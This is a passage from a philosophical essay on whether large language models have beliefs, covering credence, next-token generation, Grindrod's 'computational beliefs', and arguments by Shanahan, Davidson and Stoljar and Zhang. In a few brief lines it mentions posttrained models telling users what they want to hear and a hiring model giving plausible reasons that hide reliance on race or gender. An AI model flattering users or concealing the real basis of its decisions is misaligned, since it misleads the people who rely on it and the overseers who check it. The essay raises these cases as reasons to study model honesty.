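# Do Large Language Models Have Beliefs, and What Does Attributing Beliefs to Them Require?

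## What belief is, and how a language model produces its answers

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them questions and act on the answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model believes any of what it writes. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), a survey of the field, traces much of the disagreement to unstated assumptions about what a belief is and therefore about which evidence is relevant.

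In *Computational Beliefs*, Grindrod (2019) describes a driver who is told that there is no traffic on the King's Road on an evening when it is jammed. In one case, he hears this from a colleague who has recently come in to work and is either mistaken or deliberately misleading him. In the other, he gets it from Google Maps, which has wrongly estimated the average speed on the road from the positions of phones. He trusts the information and gets home late both times. Grindrod holds that the app has no beliefs in any ordinary sense of the word. A chatbot could also give the driver this false information. Like the app, it is a trained algorithm, but it produces the same English as the colleague and will produce more if the driver asks how it can be so sure. Whether the chatbot has beliefs, as the colleague does, depends on what belief is and on what happens inside the chatbot.

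### Belief

Philosophers use "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be true. The thing she takes to be true is a proposition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes as whatever a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, a driver may hope that the King's Road is clear, while his passenger doubts it and a colleague believes it. Belief in this sense doesn't imply faith or hesitation, so it includes obvious things, such as people's belief that they have heads.

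Most of what a person believes is not on her mind at any given moment. A man who finds plaid ties hideous still finds them hideous while he thinks about lunch. Some beliefs may never have crossed the believer's mind. Anyone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than eleven, and fewer than twelve, but memory is unlikely to hold a separate entry for each number. One proposal is that people believe such things because they can quickly derive them from something they have stored. Since some derivations are only slightly quicker than others, this proposal draws no sharp line between what someone believes and what she doesn't. The proposal also implies that searching a machine for a stored sentence and not finding it may not show much about whether the machine has the belief, since the same search would miss many human beliefs.

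Confidence varies too. A degree of belief, or credence, is a number from 0 (certain that the proposition is false) to 1 (certain that it is true), and the standard way to fix the number is by a bet. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed. Someone who thinks the restaurant three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 0.75 × $1 + 0.25 × $0, or 75 cents, and her degree of belief is 0.75. Another method, which Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe, pays people for the number they announce. A person who announces x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. If her real degree of belief is p, the payment she should expect works out as

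1 − p + p² − (x − p)²

and this is largest when x equals p. She does best by reporting her actual confidence. Neither method transfers easily to a language model, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, because the model cannot collect the money and there is no reason to suppose it would care. A model's reply to an offered bet therefore needs support from elsewhere before it counts as a measure of confidence.

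How degrees of belief relate to plain belief is an open question. Someone with one ticket in a large fair lottery may be 0.9999 confident that she will lose and still regard the matter as open. She may also simply believe that her son is at school, though she is less confident of that. If so, no level of confidence marks the point where belief begins. Some philosophers hold that a degree of belief is itself a belief about a probability, such as the belief that rain is 75% likely. *Why Credences Are Not Beliefs* (Jackson, 2021) argues against this view. A number in a language model that behaves like a degree of belief would therefore be good evidence of something belief-like, but people could still dispute whether the model plainly believes anything.

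Belief differs from hoping or imagining largely in its role in a mind. The encyclopedia lists four connections that philosophers often treat as typical of belief, and the example of the colleague can illustrate all of them.

- Belief responds to evidence. She looks down the King's Road in good light, sees a queue of cars, and comes to believe that there is a queue.
- It fits with other beliefs. If she believes that a burst pipe has closed a lane, and that a closed lane there always means a jam, then on reflection she will conclude that there is a jam.
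- It guides action, together with desires. She wants to be home by six and believes the side streets are quicker, so she takes the side streets.
- It can be voiced. When someone asks her about the road and she has no reason to hide her opinion, she gives it.

Beliefs explain actions in combination with desires. In an example from the philosopher John MacFarlane, Sam gropes about on his bedside table because he wants his glasses and believes they are there. If he lacked either the desire or the belief, the groping would make no sense. This is also why a given belief doesn't always produce the same behaviour. If two people expect rain, the one who likes getting wet may leave the umbrella at home. Many philosophers add that beliefs have a standard of correctness, since a person who believes something false has made a mistake, while wanting something that never happens leads only to disappointment.

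Theories of belief differ over which of these roles matter most, and over whether a pattern in behaviour is enough or the believer also needs the right kind of internal state. The philosopher Brian Loar put more weight on perception and action than on inference and assertion. This emphasis matters little for human adults, who do all four, but a great deal for a chatbot, which produces plenty of sentences and has at best indirect contact with roads and traffic.

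### How a language model writes a sentence

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths are numbers, called weights. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic operation is to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

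P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given the text "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a very low one to "aardvark". The program around the model then picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The chatbot produced its sentence about the King's Road this way, one token at a time.

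To get from the text to the probabilities, the model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a series of layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, differ for every text, while the weights stay fixed after training. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's list for the last position, so any information that affects the prediction has to reach that list. Researchers with access to a model can read all of its activations, change them, and observe the effect on the output, which nobody can do with a human brain. If a model internally marks some claims as true and others as false, the activations are a natural place to look for those marks.

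The program that runs a model usually picks each token partly by chance. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two tokens can follow "There is": "no", with a probability of 0.75, and "heavy", with a probability of 0.25. Before picking one, the program adjusts these probabilities using a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities don't change, and one run in four begins "There is heavy". At 0.5 they become 0.9 and 0.1, and one run in ten does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) try to infer a model's degree of belief from its answers to many different prompts, and they keep the temperature at 1 throughout.

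So a driver who asks twice may get opposite answers, even though the weights are the same and the activations are identical until a word is sampled. The difference is poor evidence that the model's belief has changed, if it has one. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more uniform, but this doesn't show that the model has become more confident. The 0.75 is also the probability of a word, not of a proposition about traffic, since "There is no" may continue as "There is no live traffic data available".

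Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they give the network the opening of a passage, have it predict the next token, and adjust its weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over what may be trillions of words. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In the second stage, posttraining, developers first train the model on sample prompts with good responses. They then have it produce several answers to one prompt, ask people to rank them, and train it to make highly ranked answers more likely. A second AI model, trained to predict the raters' preferences, usually takes over part of the rating.

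Pretraining favours whatever people tend to write, true or false. Posttraining can favour accuracy, since raters prefer correct answers when they can recognise them, but Herrmann and Levinstein remark that it also makes models better at "telling users what they want to hear". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from posttraining and from extra computation when models are used, and less from larger models alone.

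A model's context window holds the text it uses to compute the next token, typically the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the user has supplied. A new conversation starts with the same weights but a fresh context, which contains nothing from the last conversation unless the surrounding software adds it. If the driver writes that the King's Road is jammed, the chatbot can use this information for the rest of the conversation, but not in the next one unless it is carried over this way.

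Written reasoning and the output of tools, such as a search engine or a database, now also commonly enter the context before an answer appears. Developers train the most advanced models to write out a passage of reasoning first, and models that do this perform better on problems with many steps. Millière and Buckner caution against reading the passage as a record of how the model reached its answer. They cite evidence that the validity of the written steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is correct, and that training on nonsensical steps can even improve performance. A chatbot connected to a tool such as a live traffic service can have this evening's speeds in its context when it writes about the King's Road. Without that connection, it has only its training text and whatever the driver typed, neither of which contains this evening's traffic.

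Tools also let models act. Herrmann and Levinstein argued in 2024 that behaviour offers so little evidence of belief in language models because the models "simply output probability distributions over tokens" and have no robust way of changing the world. That reason has since weakened. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists performing actions on a computer among the ordinary tasks of general-purpose AI, and a system that books a route or reroutes a delivery van gives an observer more evidence than one that only answers questions.

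### Three questions about one sentence

Does the chatbot have a belief about the King's Road? Does its sentence express that belief? May the driver rely on the sentence? People arguing about language models easily confuse these questions, although for a person or an instrument the answer to one is often yes when the answer to another is no.

People can have beliefs that they don't express. A colleague who has just sat in the traffic jam believes that the road is blocked but says that it is clear, because they want company at the office. The encyclopedia gives the graver case of a Muscovite in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. For words to express a belief, the belief has to play some part in producing them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives the example of Sita, who is asked for directions from Jackson Heights to New York University.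 Her beliefs and her desire to answer sincerely lead her to assert what she does. The paper contrasts this with a model that adds a token to its input and repeats the process. The description of Sita seems right, but the contrast proves less than it may appear to, because adding a token is only the last step in producing the output, and the dispute is over what went into choosing the token.

Whether to rely on a source is also a separate question from whether it has beliefs. People rightly rely on a thermometer for the temperature without thinking it believes anything. A colleague who is bad at judging traffic may sincerely believe their advice about a route, but a driver would do well to check it elsewhere. Lacking beliefs would therefore not by itself make a chatbot untrustworthy, and being nearly always right would not by itself show that it believes what it writes.

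Whether language models have beliefs matters in practice because lying, honesty and deception all depend on what the speaker believes. On the usual understanding, a liar asserts something she believes to be false. The colleague made a mistake if she misremembered the road and lied if she remembered it correctly, though her sentence and the traffic are the same in both cases. Smolin and Wilder argue that evaluators who try to measure deception in AI systems presuppose beliefs, since deception is "inherently relative to beliefs". Without a belief to compare the output against, evaluators can count false sentences but cannot identify the dishonest ones.

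Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job candidates, recommends some of them and gives reasons. The reasons may sound plausible even if the model based its recommendation on a candidate's race or gender, and a method for finding out what the model takes to be true would help expose this. They allow that for some purposes it may be enough for a system to give robust and reliable estimates of its own uncertainty, which people can check without looking inside it.

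## Grindrod's account of beliefs that people form on an algorithm's output

Grindrod uses "computational belief" for a belief that a person forms on an algorithm's output. For example, a driver sees a Google Maps warning about the King's Road and comes to believe that there is a jam there. On Grindrod's view, the app itself believes nothing. He asks whether the driver's belief is a good one, what supports it, and whether it differs in kind from a belief the driver might have got from a colleague.

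### Which beliefs count as computational

A computational belief is a belief that someone forms on the basis of a deliverance from a machine learning algorithm. A deliverance, a term from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, is a claim that an instrument presents as true, as its makers designed it to do. Grindrod prefers this term because it lets him avoid saying that an algorithm decides or states something. A machine learning algorithm improves its own performance by adjusting its settings to data, in ways that nobody explicitly programmed. To build one that recognises lung cancer, developers can give it scans labelled with the correct diagnosis, and it adjusts its settings until it classifies enough of them correctly.

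Often nobody can explain how such an algorithm got from its data to a particular output. A neural network's method is contained only in its layout and weights, and there are far too many weights for a person to follow. Grindrod wrote in 2019 that a programmer's best option is to try various inputs and look at the results. Researchers can learn more by examining a network's activations, but the ordinary users he is interested in cannot.

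Grindrod gives three main examples. The first is Google Maps, which estimates traffic from the positions of phones. Before such apps, drivers who wanted to know about traffic had to look at the road themselves or rely on a chain of people leading back to someone who had. In the second, a hospital uses an algorithm to find cancer in scans or tissue samples, and a patient believes the result. Grindrod treats a highly accurate system of this kind as a possibility and sees no reason in principle why it couldn't outdo specialists. In the third, he imagines that a train conductor in Germany calls him a "Dummkopf". He types the word into Google Translate, gets "idiot", and believes that the conductor has insulted him. Google Translate relies on patterns in a vast body of text and existing translations rather than on a dictionary that someone compiled.

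Grindrod's account excludes beliefs that people form by reading search results, even though search engines use learning algorithms. Someone who reads on a web page that a bridge has closed is relying on whoever wrote the page, which the search engine only found. The exclusion seems to depend on whether a person put forward the claim that the user ends up believing. It can't depend only on whether people wrote the text involved, since people also wrote the text that Google Translate learned from. By that standard, a chatbot's answer is somebody's testimony if it repeats a sentence from a web page, and the chatbot's own output if nobody had given that answer before. Users often can't tell which kind of answer they have received.

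### Four tests of a successful belief

Grindrod claims only that some computational beliefs are justified and amount to knowledge. If a dating site rates two people as well matched, for example, he doubts that they can justifiably believe it. He supports his claim with four properties that philosophers have proposed to define knowledge or justification. Successful beliefs often have these properties, so finding them in computational beliefs is some evidence that those beliefs are successful too, even though many philosophers find fault with each property as a definition.

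The first property is being a reason for action. The philosophers John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley hold that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Grindrod replaces knowledge with justified belief and adopts the rule of thumb that someone who is right to act on a claim probably has a justified belief in it. The driver who sees the jam warning seems right to take another road, or to phone home to say that he will be late. Grindrod thinks the same holds for the translation and the scan.

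This test does little to show that the driver's belief is justified, because anyone who doubts that it is will also doubt that he is right to act on it. People also act sensibly on mere possibilities. A patient whose scan comes back positive should have a biopsy even if she thinks the result is probably a false alarm, because she may have cancer. She can be right to act on that possibility without being justified in believing that she has cancer.

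The second property is reliability, which a way of forming beliefs has if it mostly produces true ones. Grindrod takes this to be necessary for justification. Developers test their algorithms and require some minimum accuracy. The algorithms still make mistakes, but so do people, even in simple deductions. Grindrod gives no success rate for Google Maps or Google Translate and admits that it is hard to say how high the rate would have to be. Readers who have found either app unreliable may substitute a better future system. His argument therefore shows that a computational belief can be reliable, but testing is needed to show which ones are. He also grants a referee's point that a belief may have to be reliable before anyone should act on it, in which case the first two tests partly overlap.

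The third property is safety. A belief is safe if there is no possibility close to the actual situation in which the person holds it and it is false. Grindrod works through this test only for the jam warning. Given the same data, the algorithm would have produced the same warning. For the warning to be false, the phones on the King's Road would have to be positioned and moving as they are in a jam, with no jam there. He considers that a remote possibility and concludes that the driver's belief is safe.

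The fixed algorithm supports this argument less than it may seem to, because an algorithm that makes the same mistake every time it receives the same data is no safer for being consistent. The argument therefore depends on how rarely the data are misleading. Misleading data may be very rare on a busy road but less so on a quiet street with three phones on it, two of them in parked vans. A report that the road is clear also has to be assessed separately from a report of a jam, since in Grindrod's story of the driver who gets home late, Google Maps shows a clear road when there is a jam.

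### Sensitivity and the cancer scan

The fourth property is sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false, meaning that she doesn't believe the claim in the nearest possibility where it is false. Sensitivity differs from safety, which concerns whether the claim would be true if she believed it.

Grindrod reaches a different verdict on each of his three examples. The translation passes. If "Dummkopf" had meant something else, German speakers would have used it differently, the texts and translations would have reflected this, and Google Translate would have given another word. He can't tell whether the jam warning passes, because the closest possible situation without a jam may be one in which traffic is crawling but not quite jammed, and the app might show a jam then too. Whether the scan passes depends on how its designers balanced missed cancers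 against false alarms. He cites a description of one early system for analysing biopsies, whose designers made missed cancers very unlikely and took much less care to avoid false alarms, because a missed cancer does far more harm. Designers could also make the opposite choice.

This choice affects a patient's belief. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 scans through an algorithm, and 50 of them show cancer. The hospital can use a lenient setting, which flags anything suspicious, or a strict one, which flags only clear cases.

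| Setting (invented figures) | Cancers flagged | Cancers missed | Healthy scans flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 49 | 1 | 95 | 49 of 144 (34%) |
| Strict | 40 | 10 | 5 | 40 of 45 (89%) |

At the lenient setting, the algorithm catches nearly every cancer, but a patient who concludes from a positive result that she has cancer is more likely to be wrong than right. At the strict setting she is probably right, but the algorithm misses ten other patients' cancers. Negative results are more reliable at the lenient setting, where 855 of 856 are correct, than at the strict setting, where 945 of 955 are. The same algorithm at the same setting can therefore give excellent support for the belief that a patient is healthy and poor support for the belief that she is ill, so a single accuracy figure for the system doesn't show whether a particular belief is reliable.

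The figures also bear on sensitivity. The lenient setting flags 10% of the healthy scans and the strict one about 0.5%, so a patient with cancer who gets a positive result at the strict setting is less likely to have got one if she had been healthy. These percentages are only a rough guide because sensitivity depends on the nearest possibility in which this particular patient has no cancer, and there she may have a harmless lump that looks much like a tumour.

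Doctors use the word "sensitivity" differently, to mean the share of actual cancers that a test detects. In the example, this is 98% at the lenient setting and 80% at the strict one. The lenient setting is therefore more sensitive in the medical sense, but it is less likely to produce beliefs that are sensitive in the philosophical sense. The medical measure closest to the philosophical idea is specificity, the share of healthy scans that the test leaves unflagged. Specificity is 90% at the lenient setting and 99.5% at the strict one.

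A belief that fails the sensitivity test may still be knowledge. Grindrod borrows an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, in which sixty golfers are about to play a short but difficult hole. A spectator believes that not all sixty will get a hole in one, and she seems to know this. But she formed her belief before anyone played, so she would have believed the same thing even if all sixty had been about to do it. Her belief is therefore insensitive, but it is safe, because she could not easily have been wrong. Vogel concludes that sensitivity is a bad test for knowledge gained by induction, which means generalising from past cases. Learning algorithms also generalise from past cases, so Grindrod would not be surprised if many computational beliefs failed the test without being defective.

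### What justifies the user

Philosophers who study knowledge usually recognise a few sources of justification for beliefs, such as perception, memory and inference, and many add testimony. Grindrod considers whether each of these could justify the driver's belief about the jam. Memory can't, because the driver isn't recalling anything. Perception provides only part of the justification he needs. Seeing the warning justifies him in believing that his phone is showing one, just as seeing a bottle justifies a person in believing that there is a bottle in front of her, but it doesn't by itself justify a belief about the King's Road.

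The driver's own inference doesn't seem to be the source either. The algorithm did the extensive inference from thousands of phone positions to a conclusion about one road, so the driver deserves neither blame if it goes wrong nor credit if it goes right. Grindrod concludes that the driver has not received testimony either, although testimony looks like a better fit than inference because the app reaches its conclusion more or less on its own and passes it on to the driver. People do talk about what an app "thinks" or "says", but Grindrod attributes this to anthropomorphism.

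Grindrod settles on Sosa's category of instrumental belief, which is a belief that someone forms by using an instrument. Some instruments, such as hammers and kettles, help people do things, while others, such as thermometers, compasses and calculators, help them find things out. Grindrod groups apps with the second kind. On Sosa's account, the instrument has to be reliable within a field, so that "not easily would it then deliver any falsehood in that field". A meat thermometer, for example, may be excellent in the kitchen but useless for checking a child's fever. Sosa adds that a person who uses an instrument implicitly assumes that it is reliable, and that she needs a rational basis for accepting what it shows, though not for accepting what her own senses show.

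Grindrod goes a step further and suggests that successful computational beliefs do, after all, involve an inference by the user. This is consistent with what he said about the algorithm, because the two inferences are different. The algorithm's runs from phone positions to a jam. The driver's is short:

1. Google Maps shows a jam on the King's Road.
2. Google Maps is reliable about jams.
3. So there is a jam on the King's Road.

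The driver doesn't need to think through these steps, and after a few months of using the app he almost certainly won't. Grindrod's claim is about what justifies the belief, so it is enough that the driver's other beliefs would support step 2 if anyone asked.

### Whether the user needs a reason to trust the app

Step 2 raises a question that philosophers have long debated, which is whether a hearer needs positive reasons to think testimony reliable before she is justified in believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two sides. Reductionists hold that she does, and that these reasons must not themselves rest in the end on testimony, so her justification reduces to perception, memory and inference. Non-reductionists, whom Grindrod calls anti-reductionists, hold that she has a right to believe what people tell her unless she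 has an unanswered reason to doubt it. Grindrod labels both sides "anti-reductionism" in the sentence of his accepted manuscript that defines them, but he uses the terms in the usual way in the rest of his argument.

Reductionists worry about gullibility. They argue that if people didn't need positive reasons to believe a speaker, someone could justifiably believe a random blogger simply because she knew nothing against him. Their opponents reply that requiring such reasons would rule out much ordinary knowledge. Someone who wants to confirm that people are generally truthful may ask Bill whether Alice was right, but then she needs Carly to vouch for Bill. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having checked their record. A traveller in an unfamiliar country also seems justified in believing a passer-by who says that the hotel is three blocks away.

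Grindrod takes no side on testimony, but he is a reductionist about computational beliefs. One of his arguments is that the objections to reductionism about testimony have little force when applied to apps, because users can easily get reasons to trust an app. A driver can use Google Maps for a while and find that it is usually right. A friend might tell him that it is reliable, or Google might advertise that it is 98% accurate. He can also reason that the company would not have released an app that didn't work. Grindrod adds that apps behave more consistently than people and have no intention to mislead.

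These reasons exist, though some are weaker than he suggests. A driver who heeds a jam warning takes another road and never finds out whether there was a jam, so he can check the warnings he ignored much better than the ones he followed. The traveller who looks up "Dummkopf" because he knows no German can't check the answer at all. A company that advertises an accuracy figure has a financial motive to overstate it, and it can update the app after the user has come to trust it. A friend's recommendation is itself testimony. This fits Grindrod's position because he leaves open what justifies testimony, but a reductionist about testimony would still want to know why the driver trusts the friend.

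Grindrod's second argument is an example in which an app turns up on the phone of a philosopher named Bertrand. The app supposedly tells him whether someone has read one of his journal articles and whether that person enjoyed it. It gives no information about how it works or how accurate it is, and no well-known company appears to have made it. One day it displays a message that someone in California has read his paper and was not particularly impressed. Grindrod holds that Bertrand isn't justified in believing this, but that an anti-reductionist about apps would have to say he is.

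He is surely right about Bertrand, but the example proves less than he wants. An anti-reductionist allows a person to believe a source only while she has no reason to doubt it, and Bertrand has several. The app appeared on his phone without his asking for it, and it is hard to imagine how it could detect what a stranger in California felt about an article. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar instrument that gives no grounds for suspicion. If someone finds an unbranded thermometer on the wall of a rented flat and it reads 18 degrees, most people would say that she may believe it. A reductionist can answer that she already knows a lot about thermometers and why people hang them on walls. This answer is plausible, but it makes positive reasons very easy to find, which reduces the practical difference between the two views.

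His third argument concerns Tyler Burge, who in 1993 gave an influential defence of a default right to believe what other people say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* breaks the defence into three claims: speech and writing are signs of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge at first believed that a hearer's justification could be completely independent of experience. He later called this a large mistake, because the hearer has to perceive the words, but he still holds that her basic right to believe what she hears doesn't depend on an inference about the speaker's reliability.

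Grindrod replies that this right does not straightforwardly extend to apps. A person arguably has to tell the truth to some extent to take part in a rational community. Apps are not members of that community and face no such requirement. Burge's change of mind doesn't affect this reply, because the part he gave up concerned the role of perception, and Grindrod objects that the source isn't rational. When Google Maps shows a jam, someone at Google may once have worded the warning, but nobody had the thought that the King's Road is jammed this evening.

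### The premise that apps have no beliefs

Grindrod's reply to Burge and his rejection of testimony both depend on his claim that the app is not the kind of thing that can know or believe, and that it can't really communicate if communicating requires certain intentions. His only support for the first part is that people who talk as if apps had beliefs are anthropomorphising. This amounts to repeating the claim, since such talk is a mistake only if the app has no beliefs.

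Grindrod needs to claim both that the app lacks beliefs and that it lacks intentions, because philosophers disagree about what a hearer relies on in testimony. If the hearer relies on the speaker's belief, a source without beliefs can't testify. Jennifer Lackey argues that the hearer relies on the speaker's act of communication, whatever the speaker believes. On Lackey's view, the app's lack of beliefs would not be enough to show that it can't testify, so Grindrod would have to rely on its lack of intentions.

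Grindrod gives no argument for his remark about apps, even for easy cases like Google Maps. The omission matters little there, because hardly anyone thinks that a traffic app has beliefs or means to tell people things. But philosophers dispute whether chatbots have beliefs or intentions, and a remark made without argument can't settle that dispute.

Much of Grindrod's account would survive if some machine did have beliefs and meant to communicate them. None of the four tests involves what the source believes, and a person can get a reliable and safe belief from a witness as well as from a thermometer. His demand for positive reasons might survive too, since reductionists also require positive reasons for believing human speakers. But the classification as instrumental belief would be doubtful, because such a machine could give testimony, and Burge's default right to accept what one is told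 would become a serious possibility for its users. Grindrod also argues that nobody answers for an app's false output as a colleague would answer for hers, and that argument too assumes that the machine has no beliefs it means to communicate.

Other philosophers have tried to classify what people learn from chatbots without deciding whether chatbots have beliefs. Freiman (2024) proposes a category of "AI-testimony" with three conditions: the output has propositional content, no other human is directly involved in generating and delivering it, and the recipient experiences it as similar to a human's. A chatbot's paragraph about the King's Road easily meets all three, while a red line on a map probably fails the third. *Taking It Not at Face Value* instead classifies beliefs by whether the user regards the chatbot as an instrument or as a testifier, which depends on whether she takes its output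 at face value. Two drivers who read the same sentence can therefore form different kinds of belief.

Both proposals describe people's use of chatbots more accurately than a simple choice between instrument and witness does. But they don't replace the premise that Grindrod left undefended, because the experience of being told something doesn't make the source rational. A driver may accept a chatbot's sentence just as he would accept a colleague's, but under Burge's argument he has a right to believe it only if the sentence is a sign of thought.

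## The view that language models have no beliefs

Grindrod claimed without argument that apps have no beliefs. Philosophers and computer scientists have since argued that language models have no beliefs, though they disagree about which requirement for belief the models fail to meet. Some think a believer must be able to check its words against the world, or must understand that it could be wrong. Others think it must respond rationally to evidence, or must have internal states that are supposed to be true. A requirement that rules out a bare text predictor may not rule out a posttrained chatbot connected to a search engine, so each argument has to be judged separately for each kind of system.

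### Checking words against the world

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan (2022) imagines that Alice asks Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, and Bob thinks it is Burundi. She then asks BOT, a fictional question-answering system built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Alice might say that both of them knew. Shanahan thinks this is true of Bob but only a loose way of speaking about BOT.

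Shanahan begins with the bare model, meaning the trained network without the software around it. The network completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong", and "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". A reader sees a fact about the world and a fact about a novel, but the network is predicting likely words in both cases. Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, he notes, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that she knows that twinkle twinkle little.

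Shanahan considers the objection that a network could develop mechanisms that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, because such mechanisms help it predict text. He replies that the network would still have nothing outside the text to check its words against. Bob can look at a map, ask someone who has been there or argue with Alice, and then change his mind. Shanahan holds that a system can have beliefs about the shared world only if it can update them on evidence from that world. This is the strongest part of his argument. Pointing out that Bob also learned his geography from a book would not answer it, because Shanahan is asking what a system needs before it can have any beliefs at all.

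Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object to his further claim that the network's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth". They compare the network to an investor who cares only about her returns but still needs beliefs about companies to make money. They also draw on evolution, quoting W. V. Quine's remark that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, but it produced animals that are right about a great deal. Similarly, training rewards good predictions, and telling truth from falsehood may help a network make them. If a passage lists the journey times on three roads and then continues "so the quickest way home is", a network that works out which road is quickest will probably predict the next word better than one that relies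 on common phrases.

The same reply works against a related argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. The paper argues that models learn only to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they have must be about statistical correlations between tokens. By that reasoning, all of the investor's beliefs would be about her returns.

Still, the reply shows only that training could produce beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and describe conditions in which selection exerts little pressure towards accurate beliefs, or even works against having beliefs. Learning from text seems to be a mixed case, because a network that predicts a popular myth scores well whenever the text repeats it, whereas an animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff falls off however many others make the same mistake. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is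 largely an empirical question, and they leave open whether a network's internal states amount to a model of the world.

A language model on its own can't check whether what it says is true, but Shanahan never claimed that every system containing one must share this limitation. In 2022, he found talk of belief more compelling for a system that regularly consulted Wikipedia and corrected itself, though he stressed that it would still be very unlike a person. He was wary of models that take images, because a model may write "This is a picture of a dog" when it has detected only the kennel. He also discussed SayCan, a robot whose language model proposes steps such as finding a sponge, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which steps are possible. He thought it used language in too few ways to compare with a person. He also thought posttraining changed little, since the model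 still predicts likely words, though it now favors words that raters approve of.

Some readers took Shanahan to mean that a chatbot is only a next-token predictor and so could never have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reading and says that he was writing about when the word "belief" is appropriate. He suggests that the word was originally used in situations like one where someone asks whether a pot is full, and another person walks over, looks inside and reports back. A simple chatbot can't do this. The need for caution in using the word gradually lessens as systems gain the ability to process images, then to take actions such as fetching web pages or running code, and finally gain a body.

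Shanahan's argument is therefore convincing for bare text predictors and fairly strong for chatbots that only converse. It gives much less reason to deny beliefs to a 2026 system that can look up this evening's traffic speeds on the King's Road and withdraw what it said a minute earlier. Such a system still didn't learn language by living among other speakers, as Bob did, which Shanahan can fairly call a reason for caution.

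### Understanding that one could be wrong

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), the philosopher Donald Davidson argued for a condition on belief that looking things up may not satisfy.

1. A creature has beliefs only if it has the concept of belief.
2. Having that concept involves understanding that a belief can be false, because how things are doesn't depend on what anyone believes.
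3. A creature can have that understanding only if it communicates in language with others about a world they share.

Davidson illustrates the second step with surprise. A man believes that he has a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, he has to realize that his belief was false; being startled is not enough. Davidson thought that animals without language cannot do this, and concluded that a dog has no beliefs, strictly speaking.

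This conclusion is also the main reason to doubt his first step. A dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to believe the cat is in it, and a two-year-old seems to believe her toy is in the box long before she can explain that people sometimes have false beliefs. If either has beliefs without the concept of belief, a chatbot might too.

Shanahan notes that his argument resembles Davidson's, but the two arguments apply differently to machines. Davidson was writing about animals that lack language. A chatbot has language but may lack the shared world that the third step of Davidson's argument also requires. It is hard to say whether tools and conversations with users supply enough of that world, because Davidson had in mind speakers who respond to the same objects and to each other's responses.

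Someone who accepts the condition needs to know what behaviour would show that a chatbot meets it. An apology is poor evidence. People often admit mistakes in the texts that models learn from, and posttraining can reward giving way to the user. A better test would separate evidence from pressure. Suppose that a chatbot with access to a traffic service tells a driver that the King's Road is clear and that he will be home by six. The tester can then continue the conversation in different ways:

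- The service reports a jam on the King's Road.
- The driver says that he doubts the answer, but gives no reason.
- The service reports a jam on a road that he won't be using.

A system that understands that the facts about the road could make its claim false should withdraw both the claim and the arrival time after the first report. The driver's doubt might lead it to check again, but shouldn't by itself change the answer, and neither should the jam elsewhere. The tester could also ask where a colleague who has seen only the earlier report will expect the traffic to be. To answer correctly, the system has to distinguish what the colleague believes from what is now known about the road.

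A system might pass these tests by imitating people who understand error. The same doubt applies to a child's behaviour, and it becomes less plausible as the tests become more varied and less like the training text. A bare text predictor wouldn't pass such tests, because it will continue a story in which a character admits his mistake as readily as one in which he refuses to, and neither continuation corrects a claim of its own. Davidson's condition leaves open whether systems that reason and use tools have beliefs. It rules them out only if communication requires more of a shared life than they have.

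### Responding to evidence

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, in the sense that it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. But thinkers are by nature rational, they argue, so ChatGPT doesn't think. If believing something is a kind of thinking, ChatGPT has no beliefs either.

The argument is valid, so its success depends on what "rational" means in the premises. Thinkers don't have to be free of mistakes. A patient who treats a positive result at the lenient setting as near-certain proof of cancer is reasoning badly, but she is certainly thinking. The second premise is plausible if it means that thinkers respond correctly to evidence in many cases, or at least have the capacity to. But then a few invented facts or failed sums don't establish the first premise, that ChatGPT isn't rational. Its failures would have to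 be much more fundamental than those of a confused person.

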